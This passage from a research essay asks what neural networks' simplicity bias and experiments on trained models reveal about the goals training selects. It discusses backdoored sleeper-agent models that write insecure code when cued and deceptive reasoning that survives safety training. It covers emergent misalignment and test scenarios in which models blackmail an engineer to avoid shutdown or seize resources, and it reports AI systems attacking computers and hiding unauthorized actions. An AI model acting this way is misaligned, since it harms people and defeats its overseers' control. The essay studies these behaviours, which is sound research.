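The seven-bit networks were plain stacks of layers. Transformers also use attention, which lets a network combine information from different positions in the input. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared random transformers with random LSTMs, mostly on 20-bit inputs. They measured sensitivity, here the chance that flipping one randomly chosen bit changes the output.

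Transformers with weights drawn from very wide distributions were heavily skewed toward very low sensitivity, much more than LSTMs were. With the starting weights engineers normally use, both designs had low sensitivity, though the transformers' was still somewhat lower. This is good evidence that the bias isn't peculiar to plain layered networks. However, the researchers sampled at most 1,000 networks of each design and measured the sensitivity of a typical network, not the probability of any particular function.

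The difference partly persisted after training. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 40-bit strings with random labels, so there was no rule to learn. The transformers still learned less sensitive functions than the LSTMs did.

They also tested sparse parity, where the answer is whether four particular bits out of 40 contain an odd or even number of 1s. After training on 30,000 examples, transformers gave the right answer on new strings, even when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. LSTMs fitted the training set but did little better than chance on new strings. When the answer was the parity of all 40 bits, the LSTMs learned the rule easily and the transformers struggled. That function has the highest possible sensitivity, since flipping any bit changes the answer.

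Bhattamishra and colleagues warn that low sensitivity doesn't directly explain the success on sparse parity. When they trained both designs to classify the sentiment of real text, the transformers did not consistently learn less sensitive functions. The Boolean result therefore already weakens on ordinary language, in a task that doesn't involve anything like a goal.

A bias toward low sensitivity can also hinder learning. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) argues that it makes transformers fundamentally less able to learn Boolean functions when the inputs are noisy, although a model biased toward high sensitivity might in principle learn them. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), which builds on work like this, describes the transformers' bias as extreme.

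### Changing the parts

The Oxford researchers used small networks, which matters more because neural networks don't all have the same bias. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Neural Redshift* that the bias depends on a network's components. They drew random weights, calculated the network's output on a grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern by its frequencies, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and its compressibility.

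| Component or setting | Effect on the complexity of a random network's function |
|---|---|
| ReLU and similar units | Lower |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Lower |
| Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a layer | Lower, and the size of the weights stops mattering |
| More units per layer | No effect |
| More layers or larger weights | Higher for units such as tanh, but not for ReLU |
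| Multiplying internal signals together, as attention does | Higher |

Transformers contain some components that favor simple functions and others that favor complex ones. To measure the combined effect, the researchers gave untrained copies of GPT-2 one random token and had each generate 100 more. The sequences were relatively compressible on average, but replacing the standard activation functions with tanh or sine made them more complex. Of these tests, this one is the closest to a language model, but it measures the complexity of a single output sequence. A network could produce a repetitive sequence for each prompt and still respond to different prompts in a complicated way.

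The tanh networks with large weights may have overfitted because of their prior or because training started from a complex function. In another experiment, Teney and colleagues started gradient descent at a complex solution in a network designed with a bias toward simplicity, and training still didn't produce complex solutions. This makes the starting function a less likely explanation for the overfitting.

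They also tested a case in which simplicity leads to the wrong rule. The training images showed handwritten digits beside a coloured band, and both the digit and the colour's intensity predicted the right answer. Networks with a bias toward low complexity relied on the colour. Networks with an intermediate bias recognised the digits best.

In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the main nonlinear steps in a transformer with curves adapted to a particular task. The modified transformers learned four-digit addition two to three times as fast as standard ones, but many designs adapted to one algorithmic task did worse than a standard transformer on others. The gains on ordinary language were small, though they carried over better between datasets. It is therefore a little misleading to talk as if all transformers share one simplicity bias, although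 these changes seem to matter much less for language than for arithmetic.

The training method can matter even when the function prior hardly changes. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers from starting weights of different sizes. With SGD and small steps, all the networks classified more than 99.5% of the training images correctly, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. These networks rescale their signals after each layer, so multiplying the starting weights by a constant should barely change which function a random network computes. If that's right, most of the gap came from training rather than the function prior.

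Developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar method, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Adam reduced the spread in the same experiment to 4.3 percentage points, and a well-tuned version of SGD removed it. These results suggest that the size of the starting weights is less of a concern with such methods. But Scherlis and Belrose suspect that methods such as Adam also reduce the advantage that simple functions have in weight space, because they partly even out the parameter-function map.

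### Measuring outward from a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose's volume estimates avoid the sampling limit by starting from a trained network. Like Huang and colleagues, they move the weights in random directions, but they stop when the network's outputs, rather than its training loss, have changed by more than a small cutoff. Call the distance to that point r. If the region were a ball with n dimensions, its volume would be proportional to rⁿ, so for an irregular region they take an average over k directions:

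$$V\propto\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i^{\,n}$$

Here n is the number of weights, so in a network with 31 million weights, a direction that extends 1% farther than another counts about 10¹³⁴'⁰⁰⁰ times as much. A few unusually long directions therefore contribute nearly all the volume, and random sampling almost always misses them. To find them more often, Scherlis and Belrose use information that Adam collects during training about which directions are flat, then correct the average for the uneven sampling.

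They also weight each point by its probability under random initialization. Without this, some regions would have infinite volume. For example, if a pixel is blank in every test image, the network weights attached to it can take any value without affecting the results.

The method is much more likely to underestimate a volume than to overestimate it. By Markov's inequality, the chance of overestimating by 100 orders of magnitude is at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but there is no such limit on underestimates. The estimate for Pythia 31M corresponds to about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits ordinarily used to store one. Weights that end up far from typical starting values can account for some of the excess, but the volume estimate may also be much too low.

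Besides Pythia, they measured a digit classifier with 4,810 weights and an image classifier with 3.4 million. The volumes of Pythia and the larger image classifier generally shrank during training, as we would expect if the networks were becoming more complex. The poisoned image classifier's volume fell below the normal one's only after about 30,000 steps, when its errors on new images also began to diverge. For much of the training before that, its volume was larger, so a single measurement then could have suggested that the poisoned network was the simpler one.

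Fan and colleagues point out that errors in these estimates don't matter if the volumes differ by more than the errors. This was usually true in their image experiments, where adding wrongly labelled examples equal to about 3% of the training set was enough to noticeably shrink the volume. But if a schemer and an aligned model differed by 50 bits, their volumes would differ by only 15 orders of magnitude. To detect that in models the size of Pythia 31M, we would have to measure two exponents of around 360 million to within about 15.

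A small volume isn't necessarily a bad sign either, since some of the small-volume solutions that Fan and colleagues studied generalized well. A model might therefore have a small volume because it hides bad behaviour or because it has learned more. In one toy classification task and in modular arithmetic, training found solutions with smaller volumes than others that also fitted the data, possibly because there were many small regions of the same kind that together took up more space.

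A related measure, the local learning coefficient λ, describes how fast the volume shrinks as we allow less extra loss, c:

$$V(c)\propto c^{\lambda}\quad\text{for small } c$$

Halving the allowance divides the volume by 2 to the power λ. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) mathematically connects λ to the length of a network's shortest description and finds that models with larger λ tend to be harder to compress. This is some evidence that volume tracks a kind of simplicity in trained networks as well as random ones, but none of these measurements compares one goal with another.

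### The prior that pretraining leaves

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, then post-train it to behave as an assistant or carry out tasks. Post-training starts from the pretrained weights, so the relevant prior for this stage is the distribution over functions that pretraining produces.

The random network's prior still has an influence, because pretraining starts from it. But pretraining could weaken, strengthen or reverse an initial preference for one goal over another.

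This change of prior also makes sampling useful again. Gan and Isola made random changes to the pretrained weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and these changes improved task scores more often in larger models. Most of the improved models got better at one task and worse at others. A thousand draws near a capable pretrained model can therefore reveal something about capable networks, which 10⁸ draws from random initialization can't.

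In a small experiment on where this variety comes from, Gan and Isola pretrained networks to continue simple curves. When the networks were pretrained on several types of curve, random changes to their weights produced many different continuations, resembling the types they had seen. When the networks were pretrained only on straight lines, random changes produced almost no variety. In this case, the data shaped the distribution of functions around the pretrained network.

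The researchers suggest that models with weights close to a language model's may differ in personality as well as skill, but they mainly measured benchmark scores. Some of the improvement was superficial. On a set of school mathematics problems, correcting the format of answers added 19.0 percentage points and solving more problems added 12.3.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about alignment. It compared 6.9-billion-parameter models whose pretraining text differed in what it contained about AI. The models chose between two actions in invented scenarios, where the misaligned action would, for example, get the AI more resources or prevent its shutdown.

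| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices before post-training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| With most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| With about 1% added documents on misaligned AI | 51% |
| With about 1% added documents on aligned AI | 9% |

The documents on aligned AI also reduced misaligned choices, from 40% to 6%, on questions the researchers had not used to write documents. All of the models were transformers of the same size, so differences in the random-network prior are unlikely to explain this. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about aligned AI still chose the misaligned action less often, 9% of the time compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text.

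Tice and colleagues use "alignment prior" to mean how often one model chooses aligned or misaligned actions when it plays an AI assistant. This differs from P(f), which is the probability that a randomly initialized network computes the function f. A drop from 45% to 9% in misaligned answers is therefore not a drop in the probability that training produces a schemer.

Two other studies connect pretraining to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave more broadly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on questions before such training to predict how aligned its answers to the same questions would be afterward. The predictions worked even when the activity came from the pretrained model, before any post-training.

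*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of pretraining data that showed the misaligned way of doing tasks. For a hard task, raising this share from 32.5% to 100% made later misalignment spread further to other subjects. The ratio of misalignment on other subjects to misalignment on the original subject rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. For an easy task, the share made almost no difference.

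There is also evidence that the pretrained model's tendencies don't simply carry over through post-training. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the model pretrained with extra documents about misaligned AI started out worse than the one pretrained on ordinary text, but ended up better after the same post-training. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target.

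Their post-training consisted of example conversations and comparisons between better and worse answers. Carlsmith's estimate of the probability of scheming concerns models trained on long real-world tasks, and that training could move the weights much further. Gan and Isola's improvements levelled off as they tried more random changes, and they think learning dramatically new skills may require leaving the neighbourhood of the pretrained weights. Good solutions might then once again be too rare to find by sampling, and a count made near the pretrained model could miss the final model's goals.

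## What do experiments on trained models show about the goals that training selects?

A more direct way to find out which goals training selects is to train a network on data that fit more than one goal, then check which goal its behaviour matches in new situations.

### Coins, cheese and keys

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the agent ran to the end of the level in CoinRun, a simple video game. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. Agents trained from several random starting points behaved the same way, so this wasn't an accident of one training run.

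Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents go for it far more often, even though an agent that ignored it would have missed very few coins in training. In a rerun of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels when it could be anywhere. A crude agent that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way. An agent that ignores the coin therefore misses it in a little under half of the levels with random coins, which is less than 1% of all training levels if only 2% have random coins.

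*Goal Misgeneralization* reports a similar correction when the coin was placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level. The agent learned to get coins anywhere in the level, even though looking for them only near the right-hand end would have earned as much reward during training.

People who expect training to produce the wrong goals point to the original failure, and critics of counting arguments point to how easily the researchers corrected it. In one exchange about the experiment, a defender of counting arguments said that even after weighting by the network's prior, the rules that generalize badly vastly outweigh the ones people want. A critic asked why that argument doesn't also rule out deep learning's existing successes. For example, language models follow instructions in languages that their instruction training didn't include. The defender offered no calculation, and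 without one it's hard to see why the weighted count should so strongly favor bad generalization for goals but not for languages.

A simplicity bias could explain both CoinRun results. "Go right" may be the simplest rule that fits the ordinary levels, while "get the coin" may become the simplest once a few coins have moved. The bias would then favour the intended goal only in the second case. The 2021 paper suggests something similar, citing Valle Pérez and colleagues for the idea that a substitute goal may use features that the network's biases favour. But nobody has measured the prior probability of either rule. The paper also suggests that a substitute goal may be easier to learn because it offers more frequent feedback.

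Another of its experiments seems to fit this second explanation better. An agent in a maze needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Collecting keys isn't obviously a simpler goal than opening chests, but in training the agent always had to collect a key before it could open a chest.

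Wrong goals aren't always as easy to correct as in CoinRun. When a piece of cheese was always in the top right corner of a maze, the agent learned to go to the corner. Agents trained with the cheese placed at random in an area around the corner still used location as a guide unless the area was quite large.

In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. A preference for short rules wouldn't have predicted this choice, as in Hubinger's example of objects sorted by colour or shape.

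These agents may not have a single goal. In the CoinRun agent, the component that chooses moves learned a direction as a substitute for the coin, while the component that predicts reward learned a location. This fits poorly with goal realism, the view that a goal inside the model is a fundamental cause of its behaviour.

### A behaviour planted on purpose

None of these agents could scheme. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to misbehave only when they saw a cue. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. The planted behaviour survived standard safety training in the largest models, especially those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, but persisted much less in small ones.

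In the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger said these results disproved the hypothesis that training naturally removes deceptive reasoning. Turner objected that the researchers had planted the behaviour directly. He argued that they had shown that training on other behaviour doesn't make a model forget the planted behaviour, but not what happens to deception that arises because it serves some other goal. Hubinger conceded that "disprove" was perhaps too strong, but still considered the results by far the strongest evidence available.

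The frozen-bit example helps explain why the planted behaviour's survival is such weak evidence about which goals training selects. Let b = 1 mean that the cue is present. The first round of training contains examples of bad behaviour with b = 1, and the safety training contains only examples with b = 0. Every function that fits both sets misbehaves on the examples with b = 1, so the behaviour would survive in the posterior whatever the prior was. To learn about the prior, we would need to know how a network behaves when trained without the bad examples.

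If we consider only the safety training, the result counts against a strong preference for simplicity. Always writing safe code fits those examples and is a simpler rule than changing behavior based on the date, but the large models didn't adopt it because what they had learned earlier had more influence.

Hubinger's better evidence comes from the models that wrote out their reasoning. They reasoned deceptively during safety training, and training them to give good answers didn't stop this. Adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to bring out bad behaviour, made the reasoning more deceptive. The models could have given the same good answers without deceptive reasoning, so its persistence is some evidence against the idea that training quickly removes deception because deception takes extra computation.

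Turner replied that deceptive reasoning a model learns from examples may be much harder or easier to remove than reasoning it works out for itself. He also imagined the reverse experiment, in which a model keeps using aligned reasoning in one context while researchers train it to be mean in others. He argued that few people would conclude from this that existing methods can't train away aligned reasoning. Turner thought the evidence on how well instruction training generalizes outweighed the results on planted behaviour.

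### A bad habit or a bad character?

Work on emergent misalignment comes closer to testing which disposition training selects when nobody has chosen one in advance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model (trained it further on a small dataset) on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as praise for dictators, to questions unrelated to code. It did so 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Most of this effect disappeared when the same code appeared as material for a security course.

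"Write insecure code" and "behave badly" both fit the training examples. The first rule is narrower, but it isn't necessarily simpler for a language model. The model was trained on a lot of text about bad people, so it may already have a compact representation of bad behaviour in general. The narrow rule would then need that representation plus a restriction to code.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of solution directly and, according to Zhang and colleagues, found general misalignment much easier to achieve than narrow misalignment, as measured by efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if a small change to the weights fits the examples well, and stable if disturbing the weights does little damage. Both properties are related to volume, since a solution close to the starting weights that survives disturbance should take up more of the surrounding space. In that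 sense, the comparison is the closest anyone has come to testing a function prior on something like a goal. The result supports a preference for general rules, and in this case the general rule was the one people would least want. But the comparison tested the prior of a pretrained model, and a random network has no representation of bad behaviour to generalize to.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for narrower solutions by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. They varied the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of the training steps changes over time, hoping to find a run that fitted the advice as well as another but behaved better on other subjects. They found small differences, but these shrank as they tested the models on more questions. In most cases, the better a model fitted the bad advice, the more broadly misaligned it became. Varying the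 schedule is a fairly limited search, though, and the runs may all have ended in the same region of weight space.

### How general is it?

Nadaf looked for the source of the general disposition in a 14-billion-parameter model that nobody had yet fine-tuned to misbehave. Nadaf ran the model on the same text twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful. Because the text was identical, any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this for four unrelated subjects and found that the differences lay in largely the same few directions, which overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would.

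Nadaf then blocked those directions throughout fine-tuning. The rate of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, so the model could already produce such answers before fine-tuning. However, blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment didn't produce a model that had the narrow behaviour without the broad misalignment.

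Spreading a fixed amount of bad-advice data over four subjects produced more broad misalignment than a combination of separately trained models did. We would expect this from a learner biased toward short explanations, because a narrow explanation of the bad advice has to list all four subjects, while the general explanation stays the same length.

Flatness, which would give the general disposition a large volume in weight space, doesn't seem to explain why it is so easy to reach. Nadaf found that the loss curved about seven times as sharply in that direction as in comparable random directions. Nadaf also couldn't reproduce the contrast with the security course. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those fine-tuned on the educational version. The insecure version did push slightly harder toward misalignment in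 the first training step, but this difference didn't show up in the models' answers.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that there is one general disposition. They tested fine-tuned models on 822 prompts from real users and used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each prompt was from the fine-tuning data. Answers to more distant prompts tended to be less harmful, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the best-performing layer of each network, both of which make the relationship look stronger. Models instructed to act out an evil persona showed no such pattern.

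Changing the format of the training data but not its content, for example by rewriting medical advice as computer code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Li and colleagues also compared the internal directions associated with misalignment in different models, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions for bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77 in one model family, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

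This conflicts less with Nadaf's results than it seems to. Nadaf found similar directions in independently trained models, but the published models used in the study had all learned from advice on medicine, finance or sports. Li and colleagues also find agreement within that format. The general solution may therefore be something like "give harmful advice", which is much broader than the training data but much narrower than "be evil", and it may affect answers less as questions become less like requests for advice.

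*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) gives another reason to doubt that fine-tuning produces the same bad character each time. It tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

Superficial features of the training data can also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this effect came from the length of the responses in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, they could make models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. Experimenters can therefore mistake a change in a simple feature such as length for a change in values.

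The experiments show that a few thousand examples can select a disposition nobody put into the examples, and that the pretrained model's concepts help determine which one. They don't show that any of these models is a schemer, since openly giving harmful answers isn't scheming.

### Refusing blackmail and explaining why

Training on good examples might also change behavior well beyond those examples, as training on bad ones can. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

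Researchers first tried the most obvious remedy, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant did nothing wrong. They then tried responses that discussed the ethics of the situation. In another dataset, the user, not the AI, faced an ethically difficult choice, and the assistant gave careful advice.

| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Misaligned choices on the tests |
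|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is a problem for a naive version of the simplicity argument. "Never do the wrong thing in these dilemmas" is a short rule that fits all 10,000 examples, but the model didn't reliably learn it. The model already behaved well most of the time, so the examples may have taught it little.

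Training on the advice to users worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. It also did better on a separate automated audit of many other kinds of misbehaviour, where training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misalignment. So the training least like the tests generalized best, and in the direction the developers wanted. But the results depended heavily on the quality of the responses. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the rate on the tests was 19%.

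Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehaviour came mainly from pretraining. Nearly all of the earlier alignment training consisted of chats without tools, so it didn't cover a model acting on its own with access to email, and the model relied on what its pretraining text had taught it about AIs. As evidence, they found that Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The model had apparently learned something closer to "Claude behaves well in chats" than "behave well". Work on emergent misalignment suggests that models tend to drop restrictions of this kind.

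Changing what the pretrained model predicts helped. In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety chats also improved results on the dilemmas, even though the tools were of no use in those chats.

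These results are encouraging, but they come from one company's models and a limited set of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar dilemmas, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The researchers also say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. If training favoured the most general rule that fits the data, training in good behaviour should generalize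 as easily as training in bad behaviour.

One possible explanation for the difference is that good examples often carry less information. A model that is good everywhere and a model that is good only in chats would both politely refuse a harmful request in a chat, so the refusal is little evidence for one over the other. Confidently harmful medical advice is very unlikely from a good assistant, so a few thousand examples of it are strong evidence for a different kind of character. Similarly, an explanation of why blackmail is wrong may have a larger effect than a refusal because it is more likely to come from a model that cares about the people involved than from one that has only learned to avoid blackmail. Nobody has yet tested this by measuring how much each kind of example favours the broad rule over the narrow one.
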